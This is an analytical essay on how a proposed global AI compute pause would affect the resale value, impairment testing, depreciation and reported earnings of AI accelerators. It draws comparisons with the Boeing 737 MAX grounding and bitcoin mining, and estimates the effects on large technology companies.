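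An idling-only pause might slow chip progress even without a legal freeze. If most of the world's accelerators were switched off, cloud companies would have little reason to buy more. Chipmakers would lose much of the income that pays for research, and if production stopped they might also lose skilled workers and practical knowledge. But Nvidia's profits would let it keep designing chips for some time without new orders, and some customers might order in advance to be ready for the restart. If these pressures halved the rate of progress, the owner's loss would be 43% instead of 64%, the same as under a freeze that let one year's progress through. The two kinds of pause could therefore have much more similar effects on old chips than their definitions suggest.

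### If only some countries freeze

Customers can send AI work to data centers abroad, and companies can ship chips between countries. A freeze in one country would therefore do little to protect the value of its chips if companies elsewhere kept releasing better ones. When the pause ended, the country's data centers would buy the new chips, or their customers would rent them abroad, and the example chip would lose close to 64% of its value.

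A restriction in one place can quickly affect prices in others. On 16 November 2026, the United States announced limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips in other countries. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that within ten days, sellers were offering thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing to Chinese customers. Data centers in Asia began offering their spare capacity to American customers instead, and rental prices for computing dipped.

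Inside China, the same rule made computing scarcer. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that B300 rents there rose by nearly 10% in about two weeks, while US rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. Other supply was also growing, so the rule may not explain the whole US fall. In a partial pause, chips that one country's rules made useless could similarly move to another country and lower rents there.

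Which countries take part matters more than how many. Nvidia is American, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes its most advanced chips. If the United States and Taiwan froze new generations together, they could hold back most of the best AI hardware for a while. Huawei released a new AI chip in March 2026, but in June its output was still limited and its software well behind Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. A freeze would give Chinese customers more reason to help Huawei catch up. 方 reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have already begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips.

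A chip exempted from the pause could earn more than its purchase price in a year. Suppose a pause removes 90% of the world's computing, the low end of Buterin's range, and that customers give up about 2% of their computing for every 1% rise in rents. Rents would then have to rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, for demand to fall to the remaining supply. At that rate, the example chip, if exempt, would rent for about $7.40 an hour and earn nearly $43,000 a year. It would earn more if customers were less willing to cut back.

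Buterin's plan would exempt consumer hardware. Chinese companies short of data-center chips already modify gaming processors to run AI, and the price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro workstation card in China rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 by June. Older accelerators without the trusted chip would also be valuable in a shortage if their owners could keep them running unnoticed. A pause would therefore give owners a strong incentive to hide these accelerators, whose value a freeze on new chips is supposed to protect.

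### Shortages that kept old equipment valuable

Old equipment has held its value before when new equipment became hard to get. Nvidia chips in China are the most direct example, though the export controls did not create a shortage at first. According to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, Chinese data centers once rented out servers with eight A100s for $6 an hour, while the same setup cost about $10 in the United States. Smugglers brought in enough chips to keep rental prices low.

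That changed when US authorities tightened enforcement at the end of 2025 and Chinese customs blocked the H200s that the US had approved for export. The price of an A100 server in China rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 within months. If such a server holds eight chips, the higher price is roughly $10,000 a chip, including each chip's share of the server. Cao and colleagues give $1,900 for a used A100 alone. Companies also took second-hand A100s and H100s out of old servers and rebuilt them into systems for running trained models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*.

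Quoted prices for newer chips rose even more, but they are less reliable. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that sellers in Shenzhen ask up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price. Many such offers are not real. *倒卖B300*, an article in the Chinese magazine 财经杂志, follows a middleman who spent two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen without completing a sale. One hotel supposedly housing a seller attracted 40 or 50 people, all of them middlemen.

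A five-year-old chip can regain much of its value when buyers can't get anything better, as the A100 did in China. But Chinese buyers want old chips because they can use them immediately. A chip left idle during a pause earns nothing, however scarce computing becomes, so its price depends on what it can earn after restart. The shortage of Nvidia chips was also not the only cause of the A100's recovery, because rising memory prices made every kind of AI hardware more expensive in China in 2026.

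Used cars had a similar boom in 2021, when a semiconductor shortage held back production of new ones. The American consumer price index for used cars and trucks rose by about 37% that year. Here too, owners could keep using what they had, and government payments had left many households with extra money. The shortage reduced the supply of new cars rather than stopping the release of better models, so a halt to chip production would be a closer equivalent. Cars also improve slowly. Princeton CITP's Kshirsagar notes that used chips, unlike used cars, lose value to a new generation every 12 to 18 months. A freeze would remove that difference while it lasted, but chip owners would have to worry, as car owners do not, that two or three much better models would go on sale on the same day when it ended.

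Aircraft lease rates show more clearly how losing access to a newer model affects demand for an older one. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, the successor to the 737-800. Airlines needed replacements for about 370 grounded aircraft and for the new ones Boeing could not deliver. By May, according to Corporate Travel Community's *ALC* (2019), the head of the leasing company Air Lease was reporting higher lease rates, especially for 737-800s. Short-term leases for such aircraft rose from around $225,000 a month to as much as $300,000, according to AVweb's *MAX Grounding Boosts Wet-Lease Demand*.

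Not every old aircraft gained value. In estimates from May 2019 published by Aviation Week, 737-800s from the middle and later years of production had gained 5%, while the earliest had lost 3%. An analyst quoted by FlightGlobal during the pandemic expected a slow return of the MAX to help the rival Airbus A320 less than older 737s, because most airlines waiting for the MAX already flew older 737s. Compatibility would probably matter for chips too. A freeze on new Nvidia generations should help old Nvidia chips most, because customers could keep using their CUDA programs.

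Scarcity did not protect aircraft values when passenger demand collapsed in the pandemic. Old aircraft kept their value if they could do work that customers still wanted. Lease rates for 18-year-old passenger 737-800s fell by 25% between late 2019 and late 2021, according to mba's *737-800 Passenger and Converted Freighter Lease Rates*. Rates for 737-800s converted to carry freight rose by 13% because demand for air freight had grown.

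By October 2023 passengers had returned, but supply-chain and engine problems were still limiting deliveries of new aircraft. Johnsson reported for Bloomberg that decade-old 737s and A320s were worth about $20 million or more, and that their prices were rising at an age when they normally fall. The best case for chips after a freeze is similar, with strong demand and few new chips to compete with. But the comparison overstates how well chips would hold their value, because a new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one, while a new airliner flies about as fast as an old one and mainly saves fuel.

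The 737-800s that gained value in 2019 were still flying, so they resemble chips exempt from a pause. An idle chip is more like the grounded MAX. In the year after the grounding, the MAX's value came under heavy pressure because nobody knew when it would be allowed to fly again, according to ISTAT Jetrader (2021). Chip owners would face the same uncertainty if governments could extend a pause. Even with a perfect freeze, the example chip's loss would rise from 17% to 25% if a two-year pause were extended to three years, and to 32% if it were extended to four. Buyers would take the risk of an extension into account from the first day.

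## When would idle accelerators have to be written down?

A company must record an impairment, a write-down that counts as an immediate loss, when it can no longer expect to recover the book value of its equipment. This rule is separate from depreciation, which does not track a chip's market value. Under American rules, a two-year pause could force the owner of the example chip to write it down, while a one-year pause might not. The result also depends on which other assets the company tests along with the chip, so two companies with identical idle chips could report very different losses.

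### The American rule

American companies follow ASC 360, the part of the US accounting code that covers property and equipment. *Impairment or disposal of long-lived assets* (2023), by the accounting firm EY, explains the rule step by step.

Companies have to test their equipment for impairment only when something suggests that they may not recover its book value, not every year. The code's examples include a large fall in the asset's market price, a significant change in how the company uses it, a change in the law or an adverse action by a regulator, and an expectation that the company will probably dispose of it well before the end of its useful life. An order to switch off accelerators would meet at least two of these conditions on the first day.

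A company judges its assets by conditions at the end of the reporting period, so the date of a pause order affects when any write-down is recorded. If a government ordered a pause on 10 January, a company still preparing its December accounts would have to use the likelihood of a pause as it seemed on 31 December. Any write-down caused by the order itself would appear in the next quarter's accounts.

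Once something has triggered a test, the company decides which assets to test together. It then adds up the cash it expects from using them for the rest of their useful life and from disposing of them, subtracting direct costs but not interest on its loans. It does not discount the cash, so a dollar due in four years counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. If the total exceeds the assets' book value, the company records no loss, even if the assets would sell for far less than their book value.

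If the total cash expected from the assets is less than their book value, the company must write them down to their fair value, or market value. The loss can therefore be much larger than the shortfall. In one of EY's examples, an asset has a book value of $10 million and a fair value of $6 million. Its owner records no loss if it expects $10.1 million of cash from the asset, but a $4 million loss if it expects $9.9 million.

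The owner can never reverse the write-down, even if the asset recovers all its value. The lower figure becomes the asset's new cost, which the owner depreciates over the remaining useful life.

### Testing the example chip

When the pause begins, the example chip has a book value of $26,667 and four years of useful life left. The table shows the cash its owner could still expect. The write-downs use the same method and 10% discount rate as the earlier estimates of the chip's value.

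| Pause | Income | Cash still to come | Result | Write-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Steady | $48,000 | Pass | – |
| One year | Steady | $36,000 | Pass | – |
| Two years | Steady | $24,000 | Fail | $9,500 |
| One year | Falling 18% a year | $24,525 | Fail | $8,000 |
| Two years | Falling 18% a year | $14,685 | Fail | $16,100 |
| Two years, with a freeze and two more years of life | Steady | $48,000 | Pass | – |

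With steady income and a fixed end date, the owner avoids a write-down as long as the pause lasts no more than about 1.8 years. That limit falls within the one to two years Buterin proposes. A 21-month pause would leave $27,000 of cash and require no write-down, while a 22-month pause would leave $26,000 and require the owner to write off about $7,800.

If income falls by 18% a year, even a ten-month pause would make the chip fail the test, because so much of its remaining income comes in the first year. Without a pause it would still pass, with $36,525 to come.

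For steady income the limit follows from a short formula. If *n* is the number of years of useful life left and *p* is the length of the pause in years, the chip passes when

*p ÷ n < 1 − (yearly depreciation ÷ yearly income)*

For the example chip, the right-hand side is 1 − 6,667/12,000, or 44%, so its owner can lose up to that share of the chip's remaining life before having to write it down. That is 32 months for a new chip with six years left and less than 11 months for a four-year-old chip, so the oldest chips would have to be written down first in a pause. The limit also depends on rents. At the October 2025 rent, the two-year-old chip would have earned roughly $8,000 a year and would reach the limit after eight months.

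A generation freeze helps only if it lets the owner use the chip for longer. If the chip has to be retired on its original date, a two-year pause leaves at most $24,000 of income, with or without a freeze. But avoiding a write-down wouldn't take the full two extra years. Less than three months of extra life would be enough if income held steady, or about seven months if it fell by 18% a year once the chip was running again.

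EY advises companies to review an asset's useful life before they test it for impairment, and to use the revised life in the forecast. In EY's example the company shortens the life from ten years to seven, but an owner could also lengthen it with good evidence, such as a promise from Nvidia to keep supporting old chips. If the owner had no such evidence, an auditor might reasonably suspect that it had lengthened the life to avoid a write-down.

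Because the test does not discount later earnings, a chip that kept its four earning years would pass after a pause of any length. After a five-year pause with a perfect freeze, it would still have $48,000 to earn, although at a discount rate of 10% that money would have been worth only about $23,600 when the pause began.

These figures exclude the cost of holding an idle chip, such as space, security and any electricity the owner has agreed to pay for. In a one-year pause with steady income, holding costs would have to exceed $9,333 before the chip failed the test. That is more than $1 an hour, over twice what the chip costs to run. In a 21-month pause the margin is only $333, and holding costs would almost certainly exceed it.

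### The international rule

The international rule, IASB's *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004), lists an asset "becoming idle" among the signs that it may be impaired, so there could be little argument about whether a pause calls for a test. The company compares the asset's book value with its recoverable amount, which is the higher of its value in use and what it would fetch after selling costs. Value in use is the discounted value of the cash the company expects to earn from the asset, so a delay in earning that cash lowers it.

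The two rules give the same result in most rows of the table. They differ when the chip's expected cash covers its book value before discounting but not after. An 18-month pause with steady income leaves $30,000 in undiscounted cash, so an American company would record no loss. The discounted value is about $22,200, so a company under the international rule would write off $4,500. The rules also differ for a two-year pause with a perfect freeze if income falls by 18% a year after restart. The chip would then bring in $36,525, with a discounted value of $24,500. The international rule requires a write-down of about $2,200, and the American rule requires none.

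American companies are less likely to fail the test, but may lose more when they do. Suppose that during a two-year pause few buyers want a chip they cannot switch on, and the best price in an orderly sale is $8,000. The owner plans to keep the chip and values its future income at $17,200. Under the international rule, the owner writes the chip down to the higher figure, a loss of $9,500. Under the American rule, the chip has failed the test and must be written down to its fair value of $8,000, a loss of $18,700.

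The international rule also lets a company reverse a write-down. Muc's *Impairment Framework for Non-Financial Assets (IAS 36)* explains that the new book value may not exceed what it would have been without the write-down.

Suppose the owner expects a two-year pause, writes the chip down to $17,200, and depreciates that over the four remaining years. After one year the book value is $12,900. The government then ends the pause a year early. The chip now has three years of income ahead, worth $29,800. The owner can raise the book value only to $20,000, where the original depreciation schedule would have left it, and report a gain of $7,100. An American company would have to leave it at $12,900.

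If the pause ended on time, neither company could reverse any write-down. Value in use rises as the restart gets closer, but a company may not reverse a write-down merely because time has passed.

Since the hyperscalers follow American rules, the international rule matters more for companies elsewhere, such as Tencent.

### Which assets does a company test together?

The example so far has treated the chip on its own, but a company has to group its assets and test each group as a whole, so strong cash flows from one asset can make up for weak ones from another. Each group should be the smallest one whose cash flows are largely independent of those from the company's other assets.

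Suppose a company owns one new chip and one four-year-old chip, and a pause lasts 18 months. The old chip has $6,000 of income left and a book value of $13,333, so if it is tested on its own, the company must write it down by about $8,400. The new chip has $54,000 of income left and a book value of $40,000. If the two are tested together, they have $60,000 of income left and a book value of $53,333, so the company records no loss. A company that has been buying chips quickly will have mostly newer ones, and would benefit most from testing all its chips as one group.

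The group can include much more than the chips. As Rajgopal explains, Meta doesn't rent computing to outsiders, and its chips earn money jointly with its software, data and engineers. Meta therefore can't assign a separate stream of income to one server. It would probably test its servers together with much of the advertising business they support. If the chips were expected to bring in $10 billion less than their book value, the shortfall would not force a write-down as long as the rest of the group was expected to bring in at least $10 billion more than its own book value.

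Meta would not automatically pass the test. It uses AI to rank advertisements, so a pause that switched off nearly all its accelerators would also reduce its advertising income. EY adds that a company should reconsider its asset groups whenever it runs a test, because a large change in how it plans to use an asset may mean the asset no longer belongs in its group. If Meta decided never to restart its oldest chips, it could hardly keep counting them as part of the advertising business.

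Chips that only train future models are harder to classify, because they may bring in no cash for years. The closest case in the US accounting code is a central research facility funded by other parts of the company. The company tests such an asset against its total cash flow. Deloitte's *Grouping Long-Lived Assets Classified as Held and Used* describes one method, in which the company subtracts the book value of its other asset groups from all the cash it expects and checks whether the remainder covers the shared asset. A rich company would pass easily, but a start-up that owned its training chips and relied on investors' money might not.

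A neocloud has much less other income that could keep idle chips from being written down. It rents its chips to outside customers, often under a contract for a particular cluster, so it can tell what each cluster earns. During a pause, it would probably have to test the chips for impairment separately for each contract or data center.

A company might still argue for testing a wider group of assets together. According to Deloitte, a company that uses interchangeable trucks, planes or ships may test the whole fleet together if it can't identify the cash flow of each one. A neocloud that moves customers freely between thousands of H100s could make the same argument. A shared sales platform would not be enough, since EY says four hotels can't be grouped merely because they use the same reservation system. A contract can also justify testing assets together. If a city requires a bus company to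 run five routes, one of them at a loss, the company tests all five together because it cannot drop the unprofitable one.

Heavy shared costs can help justify a wider group of assets under the American rule, but under the international rule only whether the incoming cash is independent matters. Data centers that share staff and engineering but serve separate customers would therefore be harder to combine under the international rule.

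Borrowing does not affect the test directly, because the forecast excludes interest. But a neocloud that could not pay its lenders during a pause might have to sell its chips. Once it had committed to a sale that it expected to complete within a year, it could no longer rely on undiscounted cash flows. It would have to write the chips down to their expected sale price, less selling costs, if that was below their book value.

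When a group includes a data center, its assets have very different lives, and the company forecasts cash only for the remaining life of the most important one. If that is the chips, the forecast covers their remaining years and ends with an assumed sale of the building. Where electricity is scarce, a building with a grid connection might sell for enough that the whole group passes the test.

If the group fails the impairment test, the company spreads the loss over the group's assets in proportion to their book values, but it may not write any asset down below its fair value if it can easily determine that value. If the building is still worth its book value, the company would therefore take the whole loss on the chips.

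### Forecasting a pause with no fixed end

To forecast the chip's income, the owner has to estimate when the pause will end. The American rule lets a company use either its single best estimate or an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In an extreme example from EY, an asset with a book value of $100 million has a 70% chance of bringing in $20 million and a 30% chance of bringing in $300 million. The weighted average is $104 million, so the company records no loss. If it used its best estimate of $20 million instead, it would write the asset down to its fair value of $15 million and record a loss of $85 million.

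The same disagreement can arise with the example chip. Suppose its owner sees a 70% chance of a two-year pause and a 30% chance of a one-year pause, with steady income afterwards. The weighted average income is $27,600, just enough to pass the test, but the best estimate, a two-year pause, leaves $24,000 and fails. The write-down would then be limited to about $6,500, because a buyer would pay something for the chance of an early restart. Under the international rule, the owner's estimate has to reflect the weighted average of all possible outcomes, and discounting that average gives the same $6,500 loss.

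A small chance that the chip never earns again can reverse the result. If the owner assigns a 50% chance to a one-year pause, 30% to a two-year pause and 20% to a pause too long for the chip to earn again, the weighted average is $25,200 and the chip fails the test.

Owners would have some freedom to choose these odds, but their forecasts have to be consistent with their budgets and with what they tell other people. According to EY, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission have challenged companies whose forecasts did not match what they had told analysts. A company that had publicly warned that a pause would make its chips worthless would have trouble defending a forecast in which they returned to full earnings a year later. EY also tells companies to be wary of forecasts in which cash flow rises dramatically, and in a pause forecast it would rise from nothing to $12,000 a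 year.

The threat of a pause would be much less likely to force a write-down than a pause itself. Suppose a two-year pause might be about to begin, and the chip's expected income is averaged across both outcomes, weighted by probability. With steady income, the chip would avoid a write-down until the probability of a pause reached 89%. With income falling by 18% a year, the threshold would be 45%. Buterin expects that merely building an off switch would do developers little harm, and for write-downs this looks right as long as nobody thinks the switch is likely to be used.

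Whether a chip is written down could also depend on how the government announced the pause. Suppose it ordered a one-year pause, and everyone believed the pause would last only a year. The example chip would pass the test, with $36,000 still to come. If the government added a second year when the first ended, the chip would pass again, because the remaining $24,000 would exceed its book value of $20,000, assuming the owner had kept depreciating it while idle. The same chip would have failed if the government had announced two years at the start. Adding a third year when the second ended would cause a write-down, because only $12,000 would remain against a book value of $13,333.

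### Aircraft and bitcoin-mining machines

Airlines applied these rules to equipment that still worked when the pandemic idled a large part of the world's fleet. By the end of September 2020, Delta Air Lines had taken about 500 aircraft out of active service. It had also decided to retire 383 aircraft early, and recorded $4.4 billion of write-downs and related charges on them. According to Delta's quarterly filing, the 383 aircraft had a remaining book value of $520 million, so the charges removed roughly nine-tenths of their earlier book value.

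At least about 100 of the parked aircraft were not on the retirement list. Delta tested the rest of its fleet by aircraft type and found that future cash flows exceeded book value for every type, so it did not write down any of the aircraft it had parked only temporarily.

Delta wrote down 91 Boeing 717s and 49 of its 767s by a total of nearly $1.9 billion, even though it planned to keep the last of them until late 2025. Shortening the aircraft's lives removed years of future income from its forecast. A pause would do the same to the forecast for a chip, even if the chip's retirement date did not change.

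American Airlines also distinguished between retired and stored aircraft. It retired five aircraft types and put some older 737-800s into temporary storage. Its $1.5 billion impairment was on the retired aircraft, according to PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations. Amazon's $920 million charge, which Cooper discusses, also followed a decision to retire equipment early.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is closer to a compute pause, because a regulator ordered it. Southwest Airlines grounded its 34 MAX aircraft on 13 March 2019 and resumed passenger flights with them two years later, on 11 March 2021. The grounding reduced the airline's 2019 operating income by an estimated $828 million, according to World Airline News' *Southwest Airlines reports 47th consecutive year of profitability* (2020). That figure includes the effect of new aircraft that Boeing could not deliver.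 Southwest's filing for June 2021 describes the financial effects of the grounding at some length but mentions no write-down of the aircraft.

The main reason is probably that airliners last so long. Airlines commonly depreciate aircraft over 20 to 30 years, so a two-year grounding uses up a tenth or less of a new aircraft's life. A two-year pause would use up half of the example chip's remaining life. Southwest also received compensation from Boeing and recorded most of it as a reduction in the cost of its MAX aircraft, which lowered their book value and made a later write-down less likely. Chip owners could not count on similar compensation if a government ordered the pause.

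Falling prices can force write-downs even when machines are not idle, as happened in bitcoin mining in 2022. Mining machines are specialized computers that earn bitcoin for their owners, and like AI chips they lose value when better ones arrive. The price of bitcoin fell by more than 60% that year, and the price of the machines fell further. Marathon Digital, an American mining company, wrote off about $333 million on its machines and on deposits it had paid for more of them. Its competitor Riot wrote off about $55 million on machines. The industry as a whole kept working, and the total computing power used for bitcoin mining rose that year, but each machine earned much less.

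If the example chip kept running, its income would have to fall by 44%, to $6,667 a year or about $1.49 an hour in rent, before its owner had to write it down. In an idling-only pause, the owner could face both lost time and lower rents. After a one-year pause, a fall in income of only 26%, to a rent of about $1.86 an hour, would be enough to require a write-down. One-year H100 contracts were cheaper than that in October 2025.

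## What would idle years do to reported earnings?

A company that avoids a write-down must still charge depreciation on its idle chips. With no income to offset this, the example chip would go from a profit of $5,333 a year to a loss of $6,667. Extending the chip's useful life would reduce the loss reported each year, while writing the chip down would mean reporting most of the loss immediately.

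### Depreciation on idle equipment

Under paragraph 55 of IAS 16, the international standard on equipment, a company keeps depreciating an idle asset until it has charged the full cost, removed the asset from its books or classified it as held for sale. Under paragraph 360-10-35-49 of the US accounting code, a company may not treat temporarily idle equipment as abandoned, so the equipment also stays on its normal depreciation schedule. If the owner decided never to restart the chip, paragraphs 360-10-35-47 and 35-48 would instead require it to charge all the remaining cost, except the scrap value, by the day it stopped using the chip. For the example chip, that could mean a charge of $26,667 at once.

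Paragraph 55 makes an exception for methods that tie depreciation to use, under which the charge can be zero while a machine produces nothing. The example chip would work 36,600 hours over six years, at 6,100 hours a year, so its owner would charge $1.09 of depreciation for each hour. The owner would report neither profit nor loss during the pause. But if the chip still had to be retired on its original date, the owner would have to spread its remaining book value of $26,667 over only 12,200 hours. The annual charge would double to $13,333, and the owner would report a loss of $1,333 on the chip in each year after the restart.

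The hyperscalers generally use straight-line depreciation. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June, confirms this for Microsoft and gives useful lives of two to six years for servers and network equipment. A company could not easily change methods just because a pause had begun. Paragraphs 250-10-45-18 and 45-19 of the US accounting code would require it to show that the new method was preferable, and a method based on hours of use is better suited to machines that wear out than to machines that become obsolete.

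### Three ways to report the same pause

The table shows what the owner of the two-year-old example chip would charge against earnings in each year of the chip's life if a two-year pause began now. The chip earns nothing while idle, so the reported loss in years three and four equals the charge for that year.

| Year of the chip's life | Unchanged schedule | Life extended by two years | Write-down at the start |
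|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 together | $13,333 | $13,333 | $13,333 |
| 3 (idle) | $6,667 | $4,444 | $18,717 |
| 4 (idle) | $6,667 | $4,444 | $2,650 |
| 5 | $6,667 | $4,444 | $2,650 |
| 6 | $6,667 | $4,444 | $2,650 |
| 7 | – | $4,444 | – |
| 8 | – | $4,444 | – |
| Total | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

If the depreciation schedule stays the same, each idle year lowers profit by $12,000, the cash the chip would have earned. The owner would have charged the $6,667 of depreciation anyway, so adding it to the lost cash, which puts the cost of an idle year at $18,667, counts part of the loss twice.

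If the owner extends the chip's life by two years, the remaining $26,667 is spread over six years instead of four, and the yearly charge falls by a third. After the restart, a chip that again earned $12,000 a year would show a yearly profit of $7,556, more than before the pause, although it would earn no more cash.

The extension would need evidence that the chip will stay in use longer, which a generation freeze could provide. In an idling-only pause, two years without wear would be a poor argument for the extension, because better chips would have kept arriving and paragraph 56 of IAS 16 lists technical obsolescence among the factors that determine useful life. An owner who could justify only one extra year would charge $5,333 a year in depreciation.

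In the third case, the chip's income is falling by 18% a year, and the owner writes the chip down to about $10,600 when the pause begins. The immediate loss is about $16,100. The owner then records depreciation of $2,650 a year for four years, so the first year's total charge is $18,717.

A write-down raises the profits reported after it. The chip earns $8,069 in its first year after the pause. On the original depreciation schedule, its profit that year would have been about $1,400, but after the write-down it is about $5,400. The chip's book value at that point is $5,300, so its owner would report a return of more than 100%, even though the chip has lost most of its value.

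If a two-year pause did not extend the example chip's life, the chip would fail the impairment test when tested on its own. The companies that could keep their depreciation schedule unchanged would therefore mainly be those, such as Meta, that can test their chips together with a profitable business. A neocloud would be more likely to report the write-down.

### How much profit would the large companies lose?

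None of the five companies compared here fully discloses how much of its depreciation comes from accelerators. A new American rule will require companies to give more detail on which expenses include depreciation, but it does not require a separate figure for AI chips, and Microsoft will not have to apply it until fiscal year 2028.

Alphabet's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much depreciation comes from accelerators. According to figures on edgar.tools, the company's technical infrastructure was $204 billion at cost at the end of 2025, and servers and network equipment made up about 60% of it. Over six years, that equipment would produce about $5 billion of depreciation a quarter. This is slightly too high, because some of the equipment is already fully depreciated. But Alphabet's total depreciation in the third quarter of 2025 was $5.6 billion, so servers and network equipment must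 account for most of it. Some of that equipment is ordinary processors and storage, so half of total depreciation seems a reasonable guess for accelerators.

The next table applies that guess to three companies and assumes their accelerators earn $1.80 for every dollar of depreciation, as the example chip does.

| Company and quarter | Depreciation | Operating profit | Servers and network equipment, at cost | Profit lost if accelerators were idle |
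|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | $8.4 billion | $40.6 billion | $122 billion (end of 2025) | $7.5 billion (19%) |
| Meta, second quarter of 2026 | $6.4 billion | $18.8 billion | $98 billion (end of 2025) | $5.7 billion (30%) |
| Amazon, first quarter of 2026 | $7.3 billion (cloud only) | About $20 billion (2025 average) | $113 billion (end of 2024) | $6.6 billion (33%) |

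Alphabet's quarterly figures come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and Meta's come from the results it published in July (Meta, 2026). Alphabet would lose 11% of its operating profit if accelerators accounted for 30% of depreciation instead of half, and 26% if they accounted for 70%.

For Microsoft, recent purchases are a better starting point. It spends about $109 billion a year on processors and GPUs, at the rate of its latest reported quarter. Over a six-year life, one year's purchases would add about $18 billion to annual depreciation and, on the same assumption about earnings, bring in about $33 billion a year. Microsoft reported net income of $133.7 billion for the year to June. Its operating profit was roughly $150 billion if its tax rate was a little under 20%, so idling one year's purchases would reduce operating profit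 by about a fifth. The estimate includes some ordinary processors but leaves out all the accelerators Microsoft bought earlier.

Microsoft also received $24.1 billion from OpenAI that year, including payments under a revenue-sharing agreement. Much of that would be at risk in a pause, because OpenAI would have little to sell without computing power.

These estimates assume that every accelerator is earning money now. Switching off a chip that is training next year's model barely reduces this year's revenue, and it saves the owner about $2,440 a year in running costs. If half of Alphabet's accelerators did such work, idling the whole fleet would reduce its quarterly operating profit by only about $3 billion, or 7%. The rest of the loss would come later, when the company had no new model to sell.

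The estimate could be much too low for Meta. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) puts Meta's third-quarter advertising revenue at $63.1 billion. If weaker AI ranking reduced that by 10%, Meta would lose $6.3 billion in revenue a quarter, more than the table's estimate. A fall of about 36% would wipe out its operating profit for the quarter, even with a $9.9 billion legal charge excluded.

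CoreWeave has no advertising business or office software to absorb the loss from idle chips. The company had $46.7 billion of property and equipment in the middle of the year, mostly GPUs (Fortune, 2026). If $30 billion of that was chips already in service, with an average of five years left to depreciate, their depreciation would be about $1.5 billion a quarter. Interest cost another $846 million in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

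If every chip were switched off and no customer paid, CoreWeave would therefore lose at least $2.3 billion a quarter, even before paying for staff and buildings. That is more than three times the $709 million loss it reported. Whether customers still had to pay would depend on their contracts. CoreWeave has about $132.5 billion of unfilled orders, but a customer would have a strong argument for withholding payment for computing that CoreWeave was not allowed to supply.

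### Why a young fleet has more to lose

The share of a fleet's cost still on the books depends on how fast its owner has been buying. The table compares three companies that have each bought chips for six years and depreciate them over six years, with a full year's charge in the year of purchase. It also shows how depreciation would change if they bought nothing during a two-year pause.

| Pattern of purchases | Share of cost still on the books | Fall in yearly depreciation by the second idle year |
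|---|---|---|
| The same amount every year | 42% | 33% |
| Rising by the same amount every year | 56% | 14% |
| Doubling every year | 68% | 5% |

At the company with steady purchases, two years' worth of old chips become fully depreciated during the pause, and the yearly charge falls by a third. The company that doubled its purchases every year has so few old chips that its charge hardly falls.

The large companies' recent purchases look more like the doubling pattern. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 114% more than a year earlier. The cost of Meta's servers and network equipment rose from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion in 2025, according to edgar.tools, so at least 30% of the year-end total was added to that line of the accounts during the year. In the first half of 2026, the book value of all of Meta's property rose by $49 billion, to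 $226 billion.

Meta does not publish a separate book value for its servers. By the end of 2025 it had charged $57.3 billion of depreciation on all the property it still owned. Even if all of that depreciation had been on servers and network equipment, 42% of their cost would have remained undepreciated. If three-quarters of the depreciation was on that equipment, 56% of the cost, or $55 billion, would have remained.

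If two-thirds of the $55 billion was accelerators and Meta wrote them down by 60%, like the example chip, it would lose about $22 billion, or roughly its operating profit for one quarter, excluding the legal charge. A new chip would lose almost the same share of its book value as the two-year-old example chip. At the same rate, CoreWeave would lose $18 billion on $30 billion of chips, more than the $13.0 to $13.3 billion of revenue it expects for all of 2026.

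Newer chips pass the impairment test more easily, so a fast-growing company is less likely to have to write its chips down, but the loss would be larger if it did.

A company does not depreciate chips it has not yet put into service, but it might still have to write them down. The rule is stricter for chips it intends to sell. The company cannot rely on undiscounted future income to avoid a write-down, and must write the chips down once it expects their sale price, minus selling expenses, to be less than their cost. Alphabet now sells complete systems built on its TPUs, and Rijo notes that its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet has not explained the increase, but if much of it is TPU systems, these could be among the first chips it had to write down.

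### Profit could fall while cash improved

Depreciation does not use cash, but buying chips does. Alphabet reported a net profit of $26.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its free cash flow was –$9.1 billion because it spent more on property and equipment than the $42.3 billion of cash its businesses brought in. Meta's free cash flow was –$2.1 billion.

A pause would give both companies a reason to stop buying. If Alphabet lost $7.5 billion of earnings in a quarter but canceled half of its purchases, it would save $25.7 billion, and its free cash flow before any change in tax would rise from –$9.1 billion to about $9.1 billion. Its operating profit would fall by 19%. The extra cash would be money it had planned to spend on data centers, so the pause would not have made Alphabet richer.

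Alphabet might not be able to cancel that much. Its second-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) includes $29.1 billion of property and equipment that it had received but not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. It would owe that money whether or not it could switch the machines on. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, puts its later commitments at $1.08 trillion, some running past 2031. That is more than five years of capital spending at the latest rate, although the total may include much besides equipment. A government order might release buyers from some contracts, depending on their wording, but suppliers would probably demand compensation for others.

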